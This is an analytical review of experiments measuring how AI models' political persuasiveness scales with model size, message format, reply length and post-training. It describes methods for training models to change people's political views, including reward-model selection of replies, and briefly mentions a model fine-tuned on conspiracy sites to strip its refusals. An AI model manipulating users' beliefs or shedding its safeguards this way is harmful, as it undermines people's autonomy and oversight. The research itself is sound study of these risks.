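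The published paper is worded more cautiously than the preprint. The preprint's title described "a log scaling law for political persuasion", while the published title refers to "diminishing returns" and limits the claim to "single-message" persuasion. In the preprint's abstract, task completion "appears to account for" the larger models' advantage, and further scaling "will not much increase" the persuasiveness of static messages. In the published abstract, task completion is a "potential mediator" and further scaling "may not much increase" their persuasiveness. Dropping "law" makes sense given that a different curve fit slightly better than the logarithmic one.

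Bocconi University, where the co-author Paul Röttger works, dropped some of this caution in its account of the study. It said that frontier models were just "more likely to write a legible, on-target message", which presents the mediation hypothesis as a finding. The headline did keep the restriction to single messages, and the university noted that targeting, repetition or dialogue might matter more than model size.

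### Anthropic's comparison of Claude models

On 9 April 2024, the day Hackenburg and colleagues began collecting data, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, by Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues. Durmus and colleagues compared five of Anthropic's own Claude models in two classes, compact (Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku) and frontier (Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus).

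The researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected people's views to be less fixed, such as rules for AI companions and ethical guidelines for space exploration. They wrote one claim for and one against on each topic, making 56 claims. The models produced arguments of about 250 words for every claim, using four prompts. Three of the prompts called for a compelling case, an expert's mix of rhetorical techniques, and logical reasoning, respectively. The fourth allowed the model to invent facts and sources. Three human participants per claim also wrote arguments of the same length, with a bonus for the most persuasive author.

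The 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it, and rated their support again. Three people read each argument, and its persuasiveness score was the average change in their ratings.

Within each model class, every new generation scored higher than the last. Of the models, Claude Instant 1.2 scored lowest and Claude 3 Opus highest. The difference between Opus and the human writers was not statistically significant. Anthropic described this as a general scaling trend, in which persuasiveness increases "as models get larger and more capable".

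It is hard to estimate from that trend how much persuasiveness increases with model size, because the models' sizes are undisclosed and new generations usually differ in more than size. The best comparison is between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus, which belong to the same generation. Opus, the larger model, was more persuasive, but this is only one pair, and the two models may differ in other ways.

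Measuring opinions before and after an argument also has drawbacks. Some participants may have raised their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it. As a control, Anthropic had people read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found almost no change. But people are certain of such facts, so the control does not measure how much they would shift on an unfamiliar policy without being persuaded. Any such shift would add about the same amount to every model's score and leave the differences between models intact. Anchoring is a greater concern for estimating the slope. Most participants kept their first answer or moved up one point on the seven-point scale, perhaps because they had just given that answer. If people are reluctant to move further, the gap between a good argument and a very good one will look smaller than it is.

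The prompt that allowed invented facts was the most persuasive overall, and the prompts' effects varied by model. The published scores average over all four prompts, so a different mix could have changed the gaps between models.

Anthropic found a "clear scaling trend" and Hackenburg and colleagues found "sharply diminishing returns", but their results are compatible. If persuasiveness rises with the logarithm of model size, it will still increase steadily from one generation to the next when each generation is several times larger than the last. Both groups also found Claude 3 Opus about as persuasive as human writers. The messages were similar in length, so format does not explain why the groups described their results differently. The issues did differ, and persuasiveness could conceivably rise faster with model size on topics where views are less fixed. Anthropic's study cannot test this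 because it included no topics with hardened views for comparison.

### Later comparisons

Since 2024, developers and academics have mostly compared single messages in ways that cannot yield a slope in percentage points. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, a safety report from January 2025, contains two such tests. The first used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Human evaluators gave 3,000 grades, on a scale from 1 to 5, for the persuasiveness of replies by models and forum members. A reply by GPT-4o, o3-mini or o1 had roughly an 80 to 90% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen human reply, and there was no clear difference between the three models. In the second test, people saw two short political posts by different models and picked the more persuasive one. They preferred o1 to GPT-4o 53.3% of the time, where 50% would be a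 tie. They also preferred GPT-4o to o3-mini.

The model with "mini" in its name, presumably the smallest, thus did worse in one test and about equally well in the other. In both, people judged how persuasive a text was, which they could do without changing their own minds.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, published a month later, contains neither test. OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering its approach because real-world risks go beyond persuasive writing and depend on how content is personalised, distributed and repeated. It tested GPT-4.5, then its largest model, only in games against another model, such as persuading GPT-4o to make a payment, so the report has no result for single messages read by people.

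Academic researchers have also used models as the audience, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) had models try to persuade Llama-3.1-8B in one round or three, and larger models achieved greater gains in both. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) compared Qwen models with 1.8 to 14 billion parameters and found only marginal gains from size, with slight declines in some cases. The two results are hard to reconcile, and both may reveal little about how people respond. When Anthropic had models judge persuasiveness for its 2024 study, their scores correlated poorly with human scores. Anthropic suspected that models favour their own arguments or agree too readily with what they read.

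*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* reports a recent experiment that measured attitude change in 835 participants. They read texts on ten political issues, which the models had adapted to each person's profile. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the arguments that Anthropic had released with its study. This version changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the previous one, whereas GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text. Both Llama versions were the same size, so the gain came from training. It may overstate what such training can do for an ordinary model, because the researchers had previously trained this one on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests, which may have made it a poor persuader. Even so, the experiment supports the warning by Hackenburg and colleagues that a ceiling estimated from models without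 persuasion training may not hold for models that have had it.

The leading models of 2025 were tested on people mainly in conversations. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* cites the 24-model study's single-message format and its 2024 models as reasons for new tests, but its own experiments changed both the format and the models at once. No one appears to have repeated the 24-model design with newer models, so its slope still describes models released by spring 2024.

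## Experiments with conversations

The main evidence on how persuasiveness rises with model size in conversation comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Hackenburg and colleagues ran its three experiments with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments covered 17 models before any persuasion training, from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

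### Design of the conversational study

Participants rated their agreement with an issue stance on three 0–100 scales and explained their view in their own words. They then discussed the issue with a model and answered the same three questions again. The conversation had to last at least two turns and could continue for up to ten. Payment did not depend on length, but conversations still lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

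The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions for each conversation. The basic one was just to be as persuasive as possible, while others were to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or give plenty of facts and evidence. A model's persuasive effect is therefore an average over all eight instructions, some of which worked much better than others.

The three experiments had 76,977 completed participations by 42,357 people. The University of Oxford's press release *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) refers to "nearly 77,000 UK participants", which counts many people two or three times. Repeat participation should not bias the slope, because the researchers assigned models at random in each experiment.

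The researchers gave ten of the 17 models, all open, the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary chat conversations. The other seven came already post-trained by their developers: two Qwen chat models, GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

In the single-message study, every participant received about 200 words, whichever model wrote them. Here, people could leave a dull or incoherent model after two turns, and the slope includes any persuasion lost as a result. The slope therefore reflects how well models hold people's attention as well as how well they argue. That seems reasonable for forecasting, since people can also stop talking to a chatbot in everyday life.

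### The slopes

Across all 17 models, persuasiveness rose by 1.59 pp (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13) for each tenfold increase in training compute. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered this analysis, but not their separate fits for uniformly tuned and developer-tuned models. The slope was 1.83 pp (1.42 to 2.25) for the uniformly tuned models, presumably the source of the 1.8 figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It was only 0.32 pp (−1.18 to 1.85) for the developer-tuned models.

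The uniformly tuned models give the clearest view of size. These are their effects in the first experiment, which tested all ten:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (10²¹ operations) | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 7 | 1.24 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 1.8 | 26 | 1.68 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 4 | 58 | 3.07 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7 | 168 | 5.44 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 14 | 336 | 4.89 |
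| Llama 8B | 8 | 720 | 5.24 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 32 | 768 | 7.35 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 72 | 1,296 | 6.26 |
| Llama 70B | 70 | 6,300 | 7.95 |
| Llama 405B | 405 | 36,450 | 8.70 |

A straight line against the logarithm of model size accounts for about nine-tenths of the variation in these effects between the ten models, whether size is measured by training compute or parameters. Comparisons between individual models don't consistently favour either measure. Llama 8B had about as much training compute as Qwen1.5-32B, but it was only as persuasive as Qwen1.5-7B, which has a similar number of parameters. Llama 70B, however, was more persuasive than Qwen1.5-72B, which has slightly more parameters but had only a fifth of the compute.

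Persuasiveness may also rise more slowly with compute among larger models. A line fitted to the four smallest models rises by about 3.1 pp per tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 1.6 pp for the seven models from Qwen1.5-7B upwards. Hackenburg and colleagues kept the straight line, although among the uniformly tuned models a flexible curve predicted left-out results better by nearly two standard errors. Part of the steeper rise among the smallest models may reflect models gaining basic competence, since the smallest model's effect was barely distinguishable from zero.

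The slope among developer-tuned models is much less certain. It is estimated from only seven models, and the compute figures for five of them are outside estimates. It also depends heavily on which models share an experiment. Lines fitted within each experiment have slopes of about 0.1, 1.4 and −0.7 pp. The researchers estimate that the slope is 1.39 pp lower than among the uniformly tuned models, with an interval from 0.11 to 2.72, so the true difference could be large or negligible.

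This matters for forecasts because the models of interest are all developer-tuned. The slope among these models alone implies a gain of 0.32 pp for ten times the compute, with an interval that includes a decline, whereas the researchers forecast 1.59 pp. The pooled slope is probably the better estimate of the effect of compute alone. But developers usually change other things too, so it may poorly predict how persuasive their next model will be.

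### The issues behind the slope

The three experiments used different sets of issues. In the first, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 models in conversations about ten stances picked from YouGov polls. The stances covered different policy areas, had moderate public support, and were balanced between liberal and conservative positions. Participants then had second conversations, which covered a much larger set of issues but always used GPT-4o, so they cannot show how model size affects persuasion.

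The larger set contains 697 stances, and the second and third experiments used it throughout. About half came from topics on YouGov's website, which GPT-4o filtered for relevance. For the rest, the researchers listed 15 areas of British political debate, and GPT-4o produced six sub-topics for each area and four stances for each sub-topic. The researchers then removed unclear or unsuitable stances by hand. They did not select this set for moderate public support.

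The slope rests mostly on the ten issues in the first experiment, because that experiment supplies most of the variation in model size. For the slope among uniformly tuned models, it supplies 85 to 90% of that variation, since the later experiments included only two such models, Llama 8B and Llama 405B. The paper's headline figure of 707 issues is the sum of the two sets, and could give the impression that the slope is an average over all of them. The regression includes terms for model size and experiment, but not for issue.

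Three models argued about both sets, which allows a rough check:

| Model | Effect on the 10 stances (pp) | Effect on the 697 stances (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 5.24 | 5.92 |
| Llama 405B | 8.70 | 8.10 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.43 | 8.99, 8.45 and 8.62 |

The choice of issues made little difference to how persuasive GPT-4o was. It argued about the larger set in all three experiments, and each time its effect was within 0.6 pp of its effect on the ten stances. The 8.99 pp figure comes from the second conversation in the first experiment and covers only participants who also answered a follow-up survey a month later.

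The choice of issues may have made some difference to the slope. Llama 405B, which had about 51 times the compute of Llama 8B, was more persuasive by 3.46 percentage points (pp) on the ten stances and 2.18 pp on the larger set. These differences correspond to slopes of 2.0 and 1.3 pp per tenfold increase in compute. Another table in the supplement lists Llama 405B's effect on the larger set as 7.64 pp instead of 8.10, which would reduce the slope for that set to 1.0 pp.

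The drop from 2.0 to 1.3 could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error on the difference is roughly 0.9 pp, based on the published standard errors. The two slopes also come from experiments run a few months apart, so the experiments differed in more than their issues.

If the drop is real, a ceiling effect could partly explain it. After talking with a model, participants averaged about 64 out of 100 on the ten stances and 69 on the larger set in the second experiment. They probably also started closer to the top of the scale on the larger set, leaving a strong persuader less room to show its advantage. A ceiling would not explain why Llama 8B did slightly better on the larger set, though that may also be chance.

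The slope is still positive on the larger set, so the finding that larger models persuade better does not depend on the ten stances, though the slope's exact value might. For British political issues in general, an estimate between 1.0 and 1.3 pp is as defensible as 1.83 pp, but the lower estimate comes from a single pair of models.

### Post-training at constant size

Post-training may affect persuasion as much as model size does, which would explain the low slope among developer-tuned models. The best-known comparison is between two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. In the third experiment, the newer version was 3.50 pp more persuasive across all conditions, including some in which the researchers had added persuasion training. Without that training, the gap was 3.15 pp, about twice the gain that the pooled slope predicts from a tenfold increase in compute.

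OpenAI does not disclose how it made either version, and Hackenburg and colleagues assigned both the same outside estimate of compute. Their first experiment allows a cleaner comparison because it tested two versions of Qwen1.5-72B, one with the researchers' own chat training and one post-trained by its developer, Alibaba. Both versions had the same pre-training and were tested on the same ten stances. Alibaba's version had an effect of 8.68 pp, compared with 6.26 pp for the researchers' version. The 2.4 pp gain from different post-training was larger than the gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

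In the second experiment, the researchers trained models specifically to persuade. One method was fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other used a *reward model*, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one the reward model scored highest.

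Because the researchers applied both methods to Llama 8B and Llama 405B, the experiment shows how the gain from size varied with training:

| Training | Llama 8B (pp) | Llama 405B (pp) | Gain from size (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat training only | 5.93 | 7.64 | 1.71 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 6.72 | 7.81 | 1.09 |
| Reward model | 8.97 | 9.76 | 0.79 |
| Both | 9.07 | 9.93 | 0.86 |

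The reward model increased persuasion by 3.0 pp for the small model and 2.1 pp for the large one, so the gain from size fell by about half. This is one of the few results that bear directly on whether a design choice changes how persuasion scales with model size, but the evidence is weak. The difference between 3.0 and 2.1 has a margin of error of around 1.5 pp, and there is only one model of each size.

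Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could turn a small model into a persuader as good as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This understates the resources the small model used, because its replies passed through a reward model that was a version of GPT-4o, making the complete system far larger than 8 billion parameters. Both Llama models used this reward model, which may also be why they ended up so close together.

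Fine-tuning alone added 0.26 pp on average, which was not statistically significant. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* found a clear benefit from fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on persuasive arguments, but its participants read fixed texts, and its starting model may have been a poor persuader. Further training the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments gave no additional benefit in that study.

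For developer-tuned models, the reward model added only 0.63 percentage points on average. The researchers suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

### Comparison with single messages

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that conversation "could enjoy greater returns to scale than static messages". The smaller published slopes for conversations don't necessarily contradict this, because they are measured against compute rather than parameters. The slopes are 1.59 or 1.83 pp per tenfold increase in compute for conversations, and 2.90 pp per tenfold increase in parameters for single messages.

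Converting between them requires an assumption about training text. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters raised to some power *k*, a tenfold increase in parameters multiplies compute by 10^(1+*k*), so

slope per tenfold compute = 2.90 / (1 + *k*)

The slope is 2.90 if *k* is 0 and 1.45 if *k* is 1. The conversational slopes lie between these two values.

Converting in the other direction is easier because the parameter counts of the ten uniformly tuned models are public. A straight line fitted to these models' effects in the first experiment rises by about 2.8 pp per tenfold increase in parameters, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.0 to 3.6. Giving more weight to the more precise estimates lowers the slope to 2.6. The single-message study found a similar slope of 2.9, also per tenfold increase in parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.3.

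This does not show that format makes no difference, because the studies differed in much else:

| | Single messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | US adults | UK adults |
| Issues behind the slope | 10 US stances | Mostly 10 UK stances |
| Smallest and largest open models | 70 million and 72 billion parameters | 500 million and 405 billion parameters |
| Researchers' own tuning | 10,000 instructions and responses | 100,000 chat conversations |
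| Prompts | 3 | 8 |
| Opinion measured | Afterwards only | Before and afterwards |

The sizes of the effects suggest that these differences matter. A model of average size in the single-message study had an effect of 5.8 pp, while the ten uniformly tuned models averaged 5.2 pp in conversations. Yet when Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two formats within one experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a message by it. Something other than format must have brought the averages closer, such as the country, the issues or the mix of models, and this could also have affected the slopes. If conversation does steepen the slope, a difference in issues could have offset that effect.

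Results for the largest models give some support to the researchers' suggestion. In the single-message study, Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, and the best-fitting curve levelled off. In conversation, Llama 405B beat Qwen1.5-7B by 3.3 pp, well beyond the margin of error, and GPT-4o beat it by 3.0 pp. Large models may therefore have an advantage in conversation that does not show in a 200-word message. But the two studies used different large models, and the single-message comparison was too imprecise to rule out a gap of 3 pp. The suggestion remains plausible, but these two studies did not test it.

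### Frontier models from four developers

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le of Yale University, covers a later set of developer-tuned models. The researchers ran two experiments with 19,145 participants in all. The first, in August 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The second, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and, again, Grok 4. Developers have since released stronger models than these seven.

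Both experiments used the same two American issues: whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. In the first experiment, the chatbots always argued against the minimum wage increase and for the lower tuition.

The average effects in the first experiment were 20.3 percentage points on immigration and 13.6 on the minimum wage. These figures are not directly comparable to the 8 to 12 points for leading models in the British study, because the researchers reduced a five-point agreement scale to two categories. An effect of 20.3 points therefore means that the share of people who agreed with the chatbot's side was 20.3 points higher than in the control group. This measure counts a move from "neither" to "somewhat agree" but not one from "somewhat agree" to "strongly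 agree."

Campaign videos are a more useful comparison because the outcome measured was the same. A video of 30 to 60 seconds moved opinion on immigration by 13.5 points. For the minimum wage, the researchers estimated an effect of 5.9 points by adjusting a result from an earlier study to match their own participants. The chatbots had larger effects on both issues, but their conversations also took longer than the videos.

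The models' ranking was fairly stable. Claude came first on both issues in both experiments, and Grok 4 came last in every case except on the minimum wage in August, when GPT-4.1 had a slightly smaller effect. The researchers infer that persuasive ability generalises across issues, though two issues are limited evidence for that.

The ranking is also an average over two prompts, and it looks much less stable when they are separated. One prompt simply told the model to persuade. The other was the information prompt from the British study, which had worked best of the eight there. These are the results from November, combining both issues:

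| Model | Plain prompt (points) | Information prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 had the largest effect with the plain prompt and the smallest with the information prompt. In August, GPT-4.1 had likewise fallen from second place to last. The ranking of models thus depended on the prompt, and a scaling slope could too if larger models respond to a prompt differently than smaller ones do.

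To find out why the information prompt made GPT less persuasive, the researchers had a model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten persuasive strategies. GPT-5 with the plain prompt stood out for suggesting concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, and conversations with more of these suggestions showed larger changes in opinion. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with opinion change. The direction of cause is unclear because, as the researchers note, a model's choice of strategy may depend on how receptive the person already seems. For example, a model might suggest signing a petition only after the person has started to agree.

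Even a perfectly stable ranking would not be enough to estimate a scaling slope, because that requires each model's size, and the developers of these seven models have not published any. A ranking also gives only the order of the models. The November gap of about 7 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 would suggest a steep slope if Claude Sonnet 4.5 were ten times as large, and a shallow one if it were a thousand times as large. If it were smaller, the slope between them would be negative.

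Even if the models' sizes were known, four models per experiment would be too few to separate the effect of size from that of post-training. Each developer has its own post-training methods, and the comparisons of GPT-4o and Qwen1.5-72B show that post-training alone can make a larger difference to persuasiveness than a tenfold increase in compute.

General ability can't replace model size as a predictor of persuasiveness either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* notes that Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, about twice the score of a leading OpenAI model released three months earlier. Yet Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall in both experiments.

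The researchers conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Grok 4 took part in both experiments, so comparing the other models with it offers a way to check this. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 points with Sonnet 4 to 6.0 with Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's lead grew from 1.4 to 2.9 points, and GPT went from 1.0 point behind to 3.8 ahead. All three changes are in the expected direction, but each has a margin of error of about 5 points, and only GPT's comes close to being distinguishable from chance. Another problem with the comparison is that the November chatbots argued both sides of the issue, and some models may be better than Grok 4 at arguing for a higher minimum wage.

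## Experiments that vary format or message length

Separate studies of messages and conversations differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of format. A few experiments come closer by randomly assigning people to read a message or have a conversation, or by randomly varying how long the model's replies could be. These experiments give good evidence on the level of persuasion, but most used commercial models of undisclosed size, so their evidence on how persuasion scales with model size is indirect.

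### Conversation against a 200-word message

In two of their three conversational experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a single message of about 200 words, while others talked with the model that wrote it. The model was GPT-4o in the first experiment and GPT-4.5 in the third.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a message | 1,503 | 926 |
| People who had a conversation | 6,686 | 2,625 |
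| Advantage of conversation | 2.94 pp | 3.60 pp |
| Advantage relative to the message | 41% | 52% |
| Message effect implied by these two figures | 7.2 pp | 6.9 pp |
| Message effect as published | 6.1 pp | 6.9 pp |

In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues gave only the advantages and percentages, which imply message effects of about 7.2 pp (2.94 / 0.41) and 6.9 pp (3.60 / 0.52). The version that *Science* accepted gives the message effects directly, but its figure for GPT-4o is 6.1 pp, and an advantage of 2.94 pp is 48% of that, not 41%.

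The mismatch may come from the first experiment's two control groups. One chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as cats or dogs, and the other read a message on such a topic. If the researchers measured each format against its own control, a conversation effect of 8.6 pp would be 41% above the 6.1 pp effect of messages, and 8.6 pp is close to GPT-4o's effect of 8.43 pp in that experiment. The 2.94 pp advantage doesn't depend on the control groups, because it comes from comparing readers directly with people who had conversations.

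The two formats also differed in their instructions, because the researchers assigned the eight persuasion strategies only to conversations. At least two of these strategies did worse than the basic instruction, and the measured advantage is for an average conversation. A campaign that used only the best strategy might see a larger advantage, unless that strategy also improved its messages.

In the table, GPT-4.5 gained 0.66 pp more from conversation than GPT-4o did, and outside estimates put its training compute at about 5.5 times GPT-4o's. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the slope is steeper in conversation than in messages by about 0.9 pp per tenfold increase in compute, but they don't establish that conversation steepens the slope.

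But 0.66 pp could easily be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 1.5 pp, judging by the spread of answers that the study's published tests imply. The two models also argued about different sets of issues, and OpenAI post-trained them differently. Even the direction of the single-message slope is unclear, because from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 the message effect falls slightly if the right figure for GPT-4o is 7.2 pp and rises by 0.8 pp if it is 6.1 pp. Only an experiment that tests several model sizes in both formats could show whether format affects scaling.

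### An experiment in which conversation added nothing

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation. They ran two experiments with American adults in May 2024, one on immigration (1,862 participants) and one on political topics in school classrooms (1,819). GPT-4 wrote the persuasive text and argued against each participant's own view. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four treatments or to a control group that read or chatted about board games:

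| Treatment | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Generic message | Wrote one text without knowing anything about the reader |
| Targeted message | Wrote one text using the reader's demographics and political views |
| Direct persuasion | Gave arguments over six turns of conversation |
| Motivational interview | Asked questions over six turns, without adding arguments of its own |

Argyle and colleagues expected each treatment to work better than the last, from the generic message up to the interview. Instead, the two messages and the direct conversation had similar effects, and the interview was often the weakest. On immigration, the interview had no significant effect, while the other treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Effects on people's willingness to vote for a candidate who shared the model's position followed much the same pattern.

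Sample size probably explains little of the disagreement with the British result. Each treatment had only about 310 people per issue, but Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 pp, so they would very probably have detected an advantage of 3 pp.

The two American experiments might not have detected a 41 or 52% advantage for conversation, because on effects of 2.5 to 4 pp it comes to between 1 and 2 pp, which is around or below the smallest difference they could detect. The two studies therefore conflict if conversation adds a fixed number of points, but much less if it multiplies the effect of a message. Even then, it would be a little surprising for both American experiments to show no sign of an advantage.

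The effects may have been small partly because of the questions. On immigration, the researchers averaged answers about border spending, the number of immigrants and visa rules for businesses, whereas the British participants rated the exact stance that the model had argued for. A broad measure picks up less persuasion in every format, so it also shrinks the difference between formats. The issues were also highly divisive, which could have had the same effect.

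Length could well be another reason the American and British results differ. Argyle and colleagues deliberately kept the conversations short, and every treatment lasted between a few seconds and a few minutes, while the British conversations averaged nine minutes. If conversation persuades mainly by letting the model say more, a short one should have little advantage over a written message. Consistent with this, one-sentence summaries of the model's main argument overlapped heavily between the American treatments, so people in the direct conversation seem to have heard roughly the same case as people who read a message.

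The instructions could also matter. For direct persuasion, the researchers told GPT-4 to imitate how ordinary citizens try to persuade each other, whereas some of the British conversations used a prompt that told the model to supply plenty of facts. GPT-4 received the participant's background in both kinds of American conversation. If that had any effect, it should have favored conversation over the generic message.

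These explanations can't be separated using the two studies alone. Short conversations combined with small overall effects would be enough to produce the disagreement, even if neither experiment was flawed.

### Shorter and slower replies

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* directly tests how much an AI's output matters within a conversation. It appeared in June 2026, and a revision in November added a follow-up survey. It was designed to compare AI with skilled human persuaders, including crowd workers who had won a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

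Participants rated one of ten British policy stances, had a text conversation of two to ten turns with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated the stance again. Every AI used the information prompt from the 2025 conversational study. In the first two of the four studies, the average effect was 13.9 pp for the AI and 8.3 pp for the elite debaters.

The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write it. The AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. In the second study, the researchers therefore added a constrained AI that had to match the debaters on both counts, and compared it with the ordinary version:

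| | Ordinary AI | Constrained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 294 | 55 |
| Delay before each reply | under 1 second | 92 seconds |
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Fact-checkable claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 |

The constraint reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5), or nearly a third. The AI was then as persuasive as debaters who had returned after about eight hours of coaching. The number of turns barely changed, so the loss cannot come from people ending the conversation sooner.

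The researchers changed length and delay together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A delay of 92 seconds per reply adds about nine minutes of waiting over six replies, which could bore people or give them time to think of objections. The researchers suggest that long, rapid messages may leave less opportunity for counterargument. Slow, short replies also made the AI seem more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, but it is unclear whether that makes it more or less persuasive.

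Participants' ratings are weak evidence that length mattered more than delay. Under the constraint, their scores for the strength of the arguments and for how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while enjoyment and feeling understood fell by six or seven. This pattern would be expected if the main loss was information, but an irritating wait could also lower people's opinion of the arguments. Adding one group with long, delayed replies and another with short, instant ones would separate the effects of length and delay.

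When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who responded had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, so not much of the 4.2 pp can have lasted.

### Words and turns

If longer replies persuade better, the comparison between conversations and 200-word messages partly measures the effect of length. The median number of turns in the expert study was six. At 294 words per reply, six replies come to about 1,760 words, nearly nine times the length of a standard single message.

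The length test gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. An increase from 55 to 294 words, or about 2.4 doublings, was associated with a gain of 4.2 pp, or about 1.7 pp per doubling. At that rate, a message would need about 650 words to beat a 200-word message by 2.94 pp, and about 840 to beat it by 3.60 pp.

The conversations could easily have reached those totals. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o sent nine messages per conversation in the experiment with the single-message condition, so 650 words would be about 70 per message. GPT-4.5 sent about seven, so 840 words would be about 120 per message. Length alone could therefore account for the entire advantage of conversation. However, the estimate attributes all of the 4.2 pp to length and none to the delay, and it assumes that each doubling adds the same amount, even starting from only 200 words.

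The best test would compare one long message with a conversation of the same total length. The constrained AI's results allow a loose comparison of this kind. It wrote six replies of 55 words, or 330 words in total, and its effect was close to the coached debaters' 9.7 pp. The 200-word messages in the 2025 study had effects of 6 to 7 pp. The extra 130 words probably explain some of the difference, and the back-and-forth could explain some too. But the expert study also used newer models, a better prompt and stances that the debaters had picked as the easiest to argue.

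There is more evidence about turns, and it suggests that adding them does little by itself. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned persuasion strategies, which changed how long people kept talking. In the first experiment, participants sent the most messages when the model used deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the other person's views (7.7 on average), or moral reframing, which appeals to their values (7.2). They sent 7.0 with the basic instruction and 6.7 with the information prompt. Over the whole study, the information prompt persuaded best, while deep canvassing and moral reframing both persuaded significantly less well than the basic instruction. These figures do not prove that extra turns are useless, because people may stop sooner once a model has convinced them.

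In the American experiments, direct persuasion and the motivational interview both lasted exactly six turns, but only direct persuasion supplied arguments, and it generally worked better.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had participants talk with GPT-5 and rate their belief after each of its messages. Of the 84 people in this analysis, 44 barely changed their ratings. The other 40 shifted a lot early on and then moved partway back. If that pattern is typical, later turns add little to the effect of the early ones and may even reverse some of it.

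The sample is small, and Moore and colleagues' clustering method sorts people into groups whether or not the population divides that way. Repeated rating may also change behaviour, since someone who has just reported a new opinion might hesitate to report another. Moore and colleagues tracked what happened during conversations rather than assigning people to shorter or longer ones, so a conversation planned for two turns might persuade differently from the first two turns of a longer one.

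The conversational slope does not seem to come from people ending conversations with smaller models early. Participants sent an average of 6.5 messages to Qwen1.5-0.5B, the smallest model, and 6.7 to Llama 405B, with no trend among the models in between. The gain from size among these uniformly tuned models must therefore come from what the models wrote rather than the number of turns.

### Claim count as a mechanism

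Longer replies could persuade because they contain more facts and arguments. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

Among the eight persuasion strategies, those that produced more claims also persuaded better, by 0.30 pp per additional claim (0.23 to 0.38). The average correlation was 0.77, but with only eight strategies its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all the conditions in the study, which also varied the model, its training and personalisation, claim count accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion, rising to 75% among developer-tuned models.

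*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports an even tighter relationship between claim count and persuasion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, a straight-line fit to the logarithm of claim count explained 89% of the variation in average effect. In a statistical model that included both word count and claim count, claim count had the stronger association with persuasion.

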